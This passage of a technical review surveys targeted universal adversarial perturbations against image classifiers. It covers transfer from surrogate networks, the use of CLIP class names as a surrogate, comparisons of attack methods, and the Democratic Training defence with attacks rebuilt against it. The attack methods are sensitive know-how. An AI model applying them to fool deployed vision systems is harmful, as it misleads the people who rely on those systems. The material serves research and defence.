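An attacker who doesn't have a classifier's weights can't compute gradients through it, but can build the perturbation on a surrogate model, a network whose weights the attacker does have. The perturbation may then transfer, meaning that it also works on the classifier under attack. Untargeted perturbations often transfer well. SGA's, for example, changed 62.0% of predictions on networks they weren't built for. The transfer rate of targeted perturbations is usually close to zero.

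### Why a chosen error is harder to transfer

The linear account of universal perturbations can be used to estimate roughly how much of a perturbation's effect carries over to another model. Suppose the target's lead over one rival class is w₁·x + b₁ on the surrogate and w₂·x + b₂ on a second network. The best perturbation for the surrogate is d = ε · sign(w₁), which changes the lead on the second network by w₂·d. If all the weights have the same size and the two networks' signs agree for a share q of the input values, the lead on the second network changes by (2q − 1) times as much as the lead on the surrogate.

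In the earlier example with 150,528 input values, the lead on the surrogate rose by about 5.9. If the signs agree for 60% of the values, the lead on the second network rises by only 1.2, and if they agree for half, it doesn't rise.

A non-targeted attack can succeed even when the two networks agree poorly, because any of 999 wrong classes may score higher than the correct one. A targeted attack needs the target class to score highest. If a perturbation changed half of the second network's predictions and the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, only about 0.05% of images would be assigned to the target class.

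A perturbation that works on new images may not work on another network. Hirano and Takemoto's perturbations worked about as well on new images as on the images used to build them, but both tests used the same network. In a second network, every weight that the perturbation was fitted to is different.

### The gap between fooling and targeted success

Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of generalisation with DF-UAP. They built one perturbation for each of five networks, with "sea lion" as the target and COCO photographs as proxy data, and tested it on ImageNet images with all five. Each cell gives the fooling ratio first and the targeted success rate second, both in percent:

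| Built on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5 / 49.61 | 54.8 / 0.01 | 60.4 / 0.13 | 58.7 / 0.09 | 47.0 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3 / 0.02 | 75.5 / 62.06 | 50.5 / 0.17 | 48.8 / 0.14 | 34.9 / 0.34 |
| VGG16 | 53.7 / 0.03 | 41.3 / 0.02 | 93.6 / 82.90 | 83.0 / 13.69 | 36.7 / 0.01 |
| VGG19 | 53.7 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.02 | 83.4 / 44.53 | 92.5 / 75.61 | 35.4 / 0.01 |
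| ResNet-152 | 54.5 / 0.03 | 42.4 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 1.63 | 55.1 / 1.05 | 80.5 / 70.20 |

The VGG16 perturbation generalised well to new images, working on 82.90% of photographs from a collection that wasn't used to build it. On ResNet-152, it changed over a third of the predictions, but almost none of them to "sea lion".

Excluding transfer between the two VGG networks, the average fooling ratio on other networks is 48.7% and the average targeted success rate is 0.2%. Even 0.2% may overstate the attack's effect, because real sea lions make up 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images. If the count includes them, a blank pattern would have a success rate of about 0.1%. Twelve of the 20 results on other networks are lower than that.

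VGG16 and VGG19 are the exception, probably because they share a design and differ mainly in depth. Transfer is much higher from VGG19 to VGG16 (44.53%) than in the other direction (13.69%). The fooling ratios are nearly equal, at 83.4% and 83.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the asymmetry in transfer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their logit correlation, which here measures how similarly two networks respond to the same perturbation, can provide insight into transfer. The correlation was highest between the two VGG networks, at 0.48 and 0.55, but it predicts little about transfer beyond that pair. It was 0.36 both from ResNet-152 to VGG16 and from VGG16 to AlexNet, although targeted success was 1.63% in the first case and 0.03% in the second.

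This table covers a single target, but Weng and colleagues' average over eight targets was also below 1% on other networks.

### Rewarding a strong response in the first layer

A possible remedy is to aim the perturbation at something different networks have in common. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, looked for it in the early layers. They averaged each layer's feature maps (grids showing where the layer's filters respond to an image) and compared the averages between networks using a structural similarity index. In the first layer, VGG-16 scored 0.94 with VGG-19 and 0.57 with ResNet-152. By the sixth layer, the scores had dropped to 0.60 and 0.01.

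They therefore kept GAP's generator but added a first-layer term to the loss:

loss = 0.7 · L(f(x + d), t) − 0.3 · log ‖A₁(x + d)‖₂

A₁ is the average feature map in the surrogate's first layer. The first term of the loss moves the image towards the target class, and the second strengthens the first-layer response. Doubling the size of that response lowers the loss by 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21, as much as reducing the cross-entropy by 0.30.

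The second part doesn't depend on t, so it favours any pattern that excites the first layer, whichever class the pattern resembles. That could disrupt another network's predictions without steering them to the target. The first-layer term also causes few errors by itself. In non-targeted tests on the networks used for training, its average fooling ratio was 7.02%, compared with 84.74% for cross-entropy alone and 91.30% for the 0.7 and 0.3 mixture. Most of the mixture's advantage over cross-entropy came from VGG-19, where the fooling ratio rose from 71.88% to 93.79%.

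With a budget of 10, the targeted version had an average success rate of 66.57% over ten random classes, compared with the 52.0% that Poursaeed and colleagues reported for GAP. The 66.57% average is almost certainly a white-box result, so it isn't evidence of transfer. Hashemi and colleagues don't name the network behind it, but they used VGG-16 for both training and testing on their two illustrated targets, "hen" (74.65%) and "soccer ball" (76.75%).

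It also isn't directly comparable with GAP's 52.0%, which was measured on Inception v3. DF-UAP reached 53.4% on that network with COCO images, against an average of 73.9% on VGG16. That difference of about 20 points between networks is larger than the 14.6 points between the two generators.

All of the paper's cross-model results are non-targeted fooling ratios:

| Built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
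|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.70% | 86.67% | 49.98% | 36.34% |
| VGG-19 | 84.77% | 94.00% | 47.24% | 36.46% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.49% | 72.18% | 90.46% | 50.46% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.19% | 82.36% | 76.04% | 90.40% |

ResNet-152 was the best surrogate, with an average fooling ratio of 81.53% on the other three networks. The method beat GAP by almost 16 points when transferring from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, it reached 36.34%, well below the 63.40% reported for the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so the extra term doesn't help in every direction. The high fooling ratios also don't measure how often a targeted version would produce the chosen class on a second network. DF-UAP had fooling ratios of about 83% in two cases, but its targeted success was 13.69% in one and 44.53% in the other.

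### Using real images of the target class

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) attributes poor targeted transfer to relying on class boundaries, which differ between networks. Its generator is trained to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images match its outputs for 1,300 real images of the target class. This is meant to make the perturbed images resemble the class as a whole, instead of just crossing one network's boundary.

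The generator takes the image as input, so its perturbations are not universal, but they show that targeted transfer is possible. With a budget of 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success over ten targets was 78% to 82% on four other networks. An ordinary per-image PGD attack stayed below 2% on the same networks. The surrogate mattered a great deal, since success on ResNet-152 fell from 80.56% with ResNet-50 to 27.18% with VGG-19.

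The method can also use a surrogate trained without class labels, because it only compares features. The attack therefore doesn't need the surrogate's output layer, but the attacker still has to collect images of the target class.

### Class names in place of an output layer

CLIP, a public model that links images and text, lets the attacker describe the target in words. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers trained the two together so that a photograph and its caption would have similar embeddings.

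An ordinary classifier's output layer holds one list of weights per class and computes each logit by comparing the image's features with that list. In CLIP, the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a hen" can serve as the weights for that class. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "bus", 0.18 to "hen" and 0.15 to "teapot", CLIP classifies it as a bus, and an attack targeting "hen" succeeds on CLIP if it makes "hen" the closest phrase. An attacker who knows a classifier's 1,000 class names can therefore use CLIP as a substitute with the same classes, without access to the classifier's weights or training images.

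*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP as the substitute model to build a strictly universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for all images. The method, UnivIntruder, moves images towards the target class's name and away from the other class names in CLIP's embedding space. It compares the change in an image's embedding with the difference between the embeddings of two phrases, which should cancel out peculiarities of the proxy images. It also applies random changes to the perturbed images so that the pattern doesn't depend on fine details of CLIP.

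For ImageNet, the only target was "hen", and the proxy images came from a larger collection with ImageNet's 1,000 classes removed. The table compares UnivIntruder with CleanSheet, a universal attack that uses several surrogates trained on the classifier's own data, and with CGNC, a generator that sees each image. The figures are targeted success rates:

| Networks attacked | UnivIntruder | CleanSheet | CGNC, ResNet-50 surrogate | CGNC, CLIP surrogate |
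|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2% | 63.0% | 80.9% | 22.1% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 66.8% | 80.8% | 33.9% |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 65.2% | 85.0% | 14.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 10.5% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 70.4% | 88.4% | 45.3% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 60.7% |
| Swin | 40.8% | 27.6% | 49.1% | 10.7% |
| Average | 69.7% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 28.2% |

UnivIntruder's average is only 2.8 points above CGNC's with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and CGNC did better on four of the seven families. UnivIntruder's result is still striking, because CGNC can adapt to each image and its surrogate was trained on ImageNet, while UnivIntruder's fixed pattern had neither advantage. UnivIntruder's biggest lead is on ViT, a vision transformer. CLIP's image encoder is also a vision transformer, which may explain both this lead and why CGNC did so much better on ViT when it used CLIP.

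The rates were higher on smaller data sets, where fewer classes compete with the target. UnivIntruder averaged 96.51% on CIFAR-10 networks and 94.52% on CIFAR-100 ones. For five other CIFAR-10 targets, the averages ranged from 90.05% for "dog" to 98.45% for "truck".

### What the CLIP results depend on

These results don't contradict the near-zero transfer in DF-UAP's table, because the budget was 32/255 instead of 10/255. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that success fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 92.9% at 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. The ImageNet averages are all for 32/255, so we can't infer from them how well a universal CLIP-based pattern would work at the usual limit. In a study with ten volunteers, the patterns were largely visible at 32/255, though the volunteers rated only 32.7% of the images as abnormal.

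Using CLIP as the surrogate isn't enough either. When Xu and colleagues removed the random changes, success rates on four ImageNet network families fell to between 0.42% and 11.52%, which suggests that a pattern can overfit CLIP as easily as any other surrogate. When they kept the changes but compared images only with the target's name, ignoring the other classes, success rates were between 13.57% and 25.02%. The full method also worked with two other image-text models, averaging 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP.

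A text description specifies the target less precisely than an output layer does. On the Swin networks, "hen" was among the five highest-scoring classes for 99.7% of perturbed images but came first for only 40.8%. Xu and colleagues point out that ImageNet has several similar classes, including "rooster" and "partridge". The perturbation may push images towards this kind of bird more reliably than towards a hen in particular. The results cover only one target, so they can't show whether a more distinctive class would be easier.

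This vagueness also makes it hard to defend a classifier by hiding its exact class names. When the attack used reworded names, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", its success rate on ImageNet fell by less than five percentage points.

Adversarial training was much more effective. Thirteen CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way limited success to between 14.7% and 30.4%, although they still labelled only 56% to 64% of the perturbed images correctly. On ImageNet, methods that clean up the image or adjust the network at prediction time lost more accuracy on clean images. One cut targeted success from 70.6% to 0.6% but also cut clean accuracy from 69.8% to 32.4%.

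### Classifiers that share an encoder

Transfer is easier when the second model contains most of the surrogate. Many developers download a public encoder, which turns images into features but assigns no classes, and train a small classifier on top of it. An attacker can download the same encoder but may not know what classes the finished system uses.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the target with an image instead. The attacker picks a "threat image" and trains a generator whose perturbations make the encoder's features for other images match those of the threat image, with a penalty for visible changes. If the features match exactly, any classifier that uses only those features must give both images the same class. The attacker does not control which class that is. One classifier might label a picture of a sheep "sheep", while another that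 has no such class would label it something else.

The generator makes a different perturbation for each image, so the attack isn't universal. The paper lists "universality" as a goal, but there the word means that the attack should work on any classifier that uses the encoder.

Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders, all ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods, with three data sets of ten classes each. Average success ranged from 60.83% to essentially 100%, depending on which data sets the attacker and the classifier used. In tests with six of the encoders, average success was between 84.26% and 100% when developers also retrained the encoder for their own task. The paper gives no number for the limit on the perturbation's size, so these results can't be compared with those for a budget of 10.

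One experiment did use a universal perturbation. Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with a single fixed pattern and tested it on seven encoders:

| Classifier's data | Fixed pattern | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.94% | 99.98% |
| STL-10 | 76.08% | 99.92% |
| Animals-10 | 9.13% | 99.97% |

They conclude that a targeted attack needs a separate perturbation for each image. But the fixed pattern scored above 90% on STL-10 for four of the seven encoders, which the averages don't show. The comparison may also have put the fixed pattern at a disadvantage, because they changed no other settings. The learning rate would then have stayed at 0.0002, which may suit a generator's weights but is 25 times smaller than the rate DF-UAP uses to update pixels.

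They also trained the generator on one encoder and attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers built on others. Averaged over the other encoders, the success rate was 81% when the generator was trained on SimCLR, 79% on MoCo v2+, 76% on SupCon and 56% on SwAV. Individual results ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%, even though all of these encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same images.

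## The methods compared on the same classifiers

Most papers on targeted universal perturbations test one method, and the networks and target classes vary between papers, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing published success rates. The broadest common test comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran five methods on the same six networks to get a varied set of attacks for testing a defence.

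### Five methods on six classifiers

Three of the networks classify ImageNet photographs. Of the others, MobileNet recognises hand signs from the American Sign Language alphabet (29 classes), ShuffleNetV2 sorts the photographs of Caltech101 into 101 kinds of object, and a second ResNet-50 assigns EuroSAT satellite images to ten types of land use. For each method, Sun and colleagues chose eight target classes at random. These are the average targeted success rates before any defence:

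| Classifier | sPGD | LaVAN | GAP | SGA | DF-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59.4% | 79.0% | 51.2% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 48.4% | 50.6% | 39.3% | 80.6% | 70.1% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 28.1% | 84.8% | 46.0% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 98.0% | 27.1% | 92.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 27.0% | 44.9% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 84.2% |
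| ResNet-50, EuroSAT | 37.5% | 74.3% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Average | 49.7% | 60.1% | 63.2% | 79.0% | 77.0% |

The paper reports DF-UAP in a separate table that includes a seventh network, so the 77.0% is the average of its results for these six. The appendix gives 81.3% for the same attack, which doesn't match those results. If 81.3% were right, DF-UAP would rank above SGA.

The ranking of the methods changes from network to network. On the sign-language network, sPGD reached 98.0% and LaVAN 27.1%, while on GoogLeNet sPGD reached 28.1% and LaVAN 84.8%. LaVAN, SGA and DF-UAP each ranked first on two networks.

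The choice of data sets also affects the averages. GAP and sPGD both averaged about 45% on the three ImageNet networks, so GAP's overall lead over sPGD comes entirely from the other three networks. LaVAN averaged 71.5% on the ImageNet networks, within a point of SGA, but only 48.8% on the others, the lowest of the five methods. Its poor result on hand signs would fit Karmon and colleagues' suggestion that a patch imitates local texture more easily than overall shape, since the letters are distinguished by the shape of the whole hand.

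Adversarial accuracy shows that LaVAN failed in different ways on VGG-19 and the sign-language network. VGG-19 classified only 5.8% of patched images correctly, so over 40% went to a wrong class other than the target. The sign-language network still classified 53.7% correctly, so the patch often had no effect. SGA reduced that network's accuracy to 3.4%. This is about as low as a targeted attack can go, because one image in 29 belongs to the target class and counts as correct when the attack succeeds.

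### Target classes and tuning

Sun and colleagues drew the target classes separately for each method, so some methods may have had easier targets. In the supplement by Zhang and colleagues, DF-UAP's success rates for individual targets had a standard deviation of about 7 points on four ImageNet networks. The standard error is then about 7/√8, or 2.5 points, for an average over eight random targets, and about 3.5 points for the difference between two such averages. So a lead of less than about seven points on a single network could come from the choice of targets alone. SGA leads DF-UAP by 0.8 points on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 5.6 on GoogLeNet. Only its 10.5-point lead on VGG-19 is clearly larger than seven points.

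In another experiment on the ImageNet ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues ran DF-UAP with cross-entropy loss and got 76.4%, five points more than DF-UAP scored in the main comparison and four points more than SGA.

Tuning is a bigger problem, because Sun and colleagues don't give the perturbation budgets, step sizes or numbers of updates for sPGD, GAP and SGA. Weng and colleagues tested a method similar to sPGD that also averages cross-entropy gradients over mini-batches but uses Adam to compute the step. With a budget of 10/255 and eight targets, it reached 73.2% on ResNet-50 and 77.8% on VGG-19, compared with 59.4% and 48.4% for sPGD in Sun and colleagues' test.

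The optimiser probably doesn't explain the 29-point gap on VGG-19, because Adam and signed steps did about equally well in Shafahi and colleagues' non-targeted test. The sPGD attack may have had too few steps, a poor step size or a smaller budget. So the table is weak evidence that SGA would beat a well-tuned sPGD attack when both target a chosen class.

### Computing cost

Sun and colleagues give no running times for the attacks in the table. With the settings from the original papers, DF-UAP computes 32,000 image gradients, sPGD 200,000 and SGA 800,000. If Sun and colleagues used those settings, DF-UAP came within two points of SGA's average with 4% as many gradients.

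Zhang and colleagues ran DF-UAP for 2,000 updates and found only a marginal improvement after the first 1,000. Generating a separate perturbation for each ImageNet class would take 32 million image gradients with DF-UAP and 800 million with SGA.

The oldest algorithm, the non-targeted image-by-image method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is still slow on recent hardware. Sun and colleagues report that it took more than 40 minutes to build one perturbation, using open-source code on a machine with an RTX 4090 graphics card.

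### Comparing a patch with a faint pattern

LaVAN works under a different kind of budget, and there is no neutral way to convert one into the other. On a 224 by 224 colour image, these are the largest changes that each budget allows on the 0–255 scale:

| Measure | 10/255 at every value | Patch covering 2% of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | 10 | 255 |
| L2 norm | 3,880 | 13,990 |
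| Average change over all values | 10 | 5.1 |

The patch budget is larger by two of these measures and smaller by the third, and a real patch stays well below its maximum. We therefore can't tell from LaVAN's average of 60.1% whether its search is better or worse than SGA's. A slightly larger patch might have reversed their ranking.

Sun and colleagues also don't say where they placed the patch or whether they kept its pixel values within the valid range. Both choices made a large difference in Karmon and colleagues' tests.

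### How much the budget matters

Sun and colleagues ran DF-UAP on the ImageNet ResNet-50 with three budgets and the same target classes:

| Budget | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5/255 | 27.4% |
| 10/255 | 71.4% |
| 15/255 | 91.3% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 5/255 to 10/255 added 44 points, more than the 29 points between the best and worst averages in the five-method comparison. A weak method can therefore easily outscore a strong one if it has a larger budget.

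This matters for judging the image-by-image method of Hirano and Takemoto, which Sun and colleagues didn't test. Its ImageNet budgets were L2 limits of 3,000 and 4,000. A pattern within 10/255 has an L2 norm of at most about 3,880, so it also fits within the limit of 4,000. Spread evenly over the image, a norm of 3,000 is a change of 7.7 per value, and 4,000 is a change of 10.3. The averages for their three target classes are:

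| L2 limit | Even change per value | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 7.7 | 62.5% | 44.6% |
| 4,000 | 10.3 | 85.0% | 70.8% |

At the higher limit, the method's results are in the same range as those of DF-UAP, which scored 71.4% and 70.1% on the same two architectures in Sun and colleagues' test. At the lower limit of 7.7/255, the method scored 62.5% on ResNet-50. Interpolating linearly between DF-UAP's results at 5/255 and 10/255 gives an estimate of about 51% at that limit.

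Hirano and Takemoto's method has an advantage in this comparison because its L2 limit lets the attacker make larger changes where they help most and smaller ones elsewhere. Three targets are also too few for a reliable average. Still, there is no sign in the converted figures that building the perturbation one image at a time makes it much weaker.

The CIFAR-10 results are also consistent. CIFAR-10 images have an average norm of 7,381 over 3,072 values. Hirano and Takemoto achieved success rates above 80% with a budget of 5% of that norm, which is equivalent to changing every value by 6.7. In Sun and colleagues' tests on a different CIFAR-10 network, DF-UAP reached 93.3%.

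### Direct optimisation and generators

Weng and colleagues compared direct optimisation of the pixels with training a generator under matched conditions, with a budget of 10/255. Many of their results, including all the tests against defences, are non-targeted. They also ran targeted attacks on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with these average targeted success rates:

| Loss | Direct, ImageNet | Generator, ImageNet | Direct, COCO | Generator, COCO |
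|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between logits | 78.09% | 70.04% | 78.37% | 70.19% |
| Cross-entropy | 76.59% | 69.00% | 74.63% | 73.25% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 76.65% | 71.92% | 74.46% | 73.37% |

Direct optimisation did better in every targeted comparison, even though it had to find one fixed pattern while the generator could adapt its output to each image. The generator had usually done as well or better in the non-targeted tests. It could also have produced a fixed pattern, so its lower targeted scores must come from the training. With cross-entropy and ImageNet images, most of the gap came from ResNet-50, where the generator reached 54.7% and direct optimisation 73.2%. On VGG-16, the generator was about a point ahead.

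The last two rows also reveal how much the results vary by chance. As Weng and colleagues write it, the relative loss is the cross-entropy for the target class plus the cross-entropy of the clean image for its original class:

relative loss = L(f(x + d), t) + L(f(x), c)

The second term doesn't contain d, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and both rows describe the same attack. Their results on individual networks still differ, by at most half a point for direct optimisation and by up to 4.2 points for the generator. The generator's deficit of about eight points with the margin loss is therefore probably real, but a deficit of one point with COCO images may not be.

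Different losses also seem to lead to similar patterns. For the target "goose", Weng and colleagues built perturbations on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and gave each to a third network, DenseNet-121. The logits from the ResNet-50 perturbations made with cross-entropy and margin losses had a correlation of 0.90. Correlations between ResNet-50 and VGG-19 perturbations were much lower, so changing the attacked network affects the pattern far more than changing the loss.

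Transfer also depends on the network used to build the perturbation. At the usual budget, perturbations built on VGG-19 almost never produced the chosen class on other networks. Those built directly on ResNet-50, with the margin loss and ImageNet images, produced it on 18.4% of images for DenseNet-121, 14.4% for ResNet-18 and 2.6% for GoogLeNet. These fixed patterns averaged 11.8% across the three networks, compared with 21.5% for the image-fed generator, also built on ResNet-50.

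### DF-UAP and GAP

GAP's universal mode, which Poursaeed and colleagues introduced, produces a fixed pattern and so allows a fairer comparison. The supplement by Zhang and colleagues compares it with DF-UAP on Inception v3 for three target classes:

| Target class | GAP, ImageNet | DF-UAP, ImageNet | DF-UAP, COCO | DF-UAP, Pascal VOC | DF-UAP, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer ball | 74.1% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
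| Knot | 63.6% | 67.8% | 64.2% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Finch | 61.8% | 73.2% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 61.2% |

When both methods used ImageNet images, DF-UAP scored 6.5 points higher on average, mostly because of its lead on the target class "finch". It still did better on all three targets with COCO images, but did worse on all three with Places365 images.

Zhang and colleagues took GAP's figures from the original paper instead of running it themselves, which has the advantage that GAP's inventors had tuned it. In Sun and colleagues' test, DF-UAP led GAP by an average of 21 points on the three ImageNet networks. The two studies used different networks and targets, but a lead that large suggests that Sun and colleagues' version of GAP may not have been well tuned.

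### Low entropy in deep layers

Although the five methods search in different ways, Sun and colleagues found that their perturbations have a similar effect inside the network. They measured the entropy of each layer, which is high when many units respond about equally and low when a few respond much more strongly than the rest. The calculation applies softmax to the layer's outputs, which gives each unit k a share p(k), and then computes:

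H = −(sum over k of p(k) · log p(k))

If a layer had four units that all output 0, each unit's share would be 0.25 and the entropy would be 1.39. If the first unit output 5 instead, its share would rise to 0.98 and the entropy would fall to 0.12.

Sun and colleagues ran each network on clean images, on the same images with a DF-UAP perturbation, and on the perturbation alone. In the early layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropy, but the two groups overlapped. In the deepest layers, the two groups separated clearly. The perturbation alone also had low entropy there, close to that of the perturbed images.

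For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the entropy was 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for perturbed ones. A layer has entropy H if e^H of its units respond equally and the rest not at all, so this drop is equivalent to going from about 1,200 active units to about 280. The perturbations from sPGD, LaVAN, GAP and SGA also lowered entropy in the deep layers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a few features from the perturbation dominate the prediction, which supports the dominant-feature account. Their result also adds to the logit correlations by showing roughly where in the network the perturbation begins to dominate. But the clean images may not be the right comparison. A targeted attack makes the network very confident in its prediction, and ordinary photographs that the network classifies just as confidently might also have low entropy.

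One of their own experiments shows that low entropy isn't necessary for the attack. They added a term to DF-UAP's loss that let the attacker raise the entropy, and varied its weight between 0 and 1. These are some of the results on Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50:

| Weight on entropy | Targeted success rate | Entropy of perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% | 5.62 |
| 0.5 | 75.9% | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 7.43 |

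At a weight of 0.5, perturbed images had almost the same entropy as clean ones, and the attack worked about as well as before. A detector that checked only for low entropy would miss this attack. These methods therefore usually produce low entropy but don't depend on it.

### Training on low-entropy images

The defence that Sun and colleagues built on this finding, Democratic Training, fine-tunes an existing network on a small set of clean images, at most 5% of the training set. For each batch, it does the following:

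1. Change each image in several small steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, keeping the total change within a limit such as 10/255.
2. Calculate the cross-entropy for the correct class on both the changed images and the clean ones.
3. Update the network's weights to lower a weighted average of the two losses.

This is a form of adversarial training, but the images aren't perturbed toward any particular class. The defender doesn't need to build universal perturbations or guess the attacker's target. Fine-tuning took between 7 and 36 minutes per network.

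To test the repaired networks, they first used the perturbations built for the original ones:

| Method | Targeted success before | Targeted success after | Accuracy on perturbed images after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sPGD | 49.7% | 0.9% | 73.4% |
| LaVAN | 60.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| GAP | 63.2% | 2.5% | 71.3% |
| SGA | 79.0% | 2.9% | 66.2% |
| DF-UAP, seven networks | 79.4% | 2.8% | 69.3% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by about two points on average. VGG-19 was harder to repair, as SGA still succeeded on 9.6% of images and the network classified only 34.3% correctly with the LaVAN patch. The defence was also less effective against non-targeted DF-UAP perturbations, which still changed 30.0% of predictions on average and 55.9% on VGG-19.

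Sun and colleagues' comparison of targeted and non-targeted adversarial fine-tuning suggests that the change in the classifier's weights doesn't fully explain why old perturbations work less often after targeted fine-tuning. With the same number of clean images, the old perturbations succeeded 45.5% of the time after non-targeted fine-tuning and 16.7% of the time after targeted fine-tuning, in which the defender knew the attacker's class.

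The repaired ResNet-50 also resisted the perturbations designed to keep entropy high, which succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Those perturbations don't have the low entropy that the network learned to handle, so the defence's rationale can't fully explain this resistance. The defence may work partly as general training against small pixel changes.

Comparisons with two stronger defences are less clear. The paper reports that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, cut targeted success to 2.2% and left 81.6% of perturbed images correctly classified, but lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points. The six original networks average about 81% on clean images, so TRADES would bring them down to about 70%, well below its reported accuracy on perturbed images. The figures for DensePure, which removes noise from several copies of each image and takes a vote, are inconsistent in the same way. These two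 results probably cover a different selection of networks, so they don't show which defence is better.

### Attacks rebuilt against the repaired networks

An attacker who has the repaired network's weights can build a new perturbation for it. Sun and colleagues did this with DF-UAP on all six networks, using the same settings and target classes as before:

| Classifier | Original network | Repaired network, new perturbation |
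|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT | 78.4% | 36.9% |

The average is 23.6%, so the defence makes the attack much harder but doesn't stop it. This average is also several times the rate for old perturbations.

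The choice of attack can matter as much as the defence. On Caltech101, DF-UAP did better against the repaired network (40.9%) than sPGD did against the original one (27.0%). On EuroSAT, the corresponding rates were nearly equal, at 36.9% and 37.5%. Testing the original networks only with sPGD could have made them seem fairly robust.

Sun and colleagues also rebuilt the sPGD and GAP attacks against the repaired ImageNet ResNet-50. sPGD reached 16.5%, DF-UAP 11.5% and GAP 1.1%. DF-UAP had led sPGD by 12 points on the original network, so the repair reversed their order. A method's rank on ordinary classifiers is therefore a poor guide to which attack to use against a defended one.

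GAP's result reflects the limits of GAP more than the robustness of the network. If the budgets were the same, there were patterns that worked on 16.5% of images, and GAP's generator found none nearly as effective. The three attacks also kept their old settings, although a network with different gradients may need other step sizes or more updates. The highest achievable success rate against the repaired ResNet-50 is therefore at least 16.5% for these targets and could be considerably higher.

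Sun and colleagues didn't rebuild LaVAN or SGA, which had the highest average in their five-method comparison. They left vision transformers to future work. No other group appears to have published a test of Democratic Training, so its results still depend on attacks that its inventors chose and tuned.
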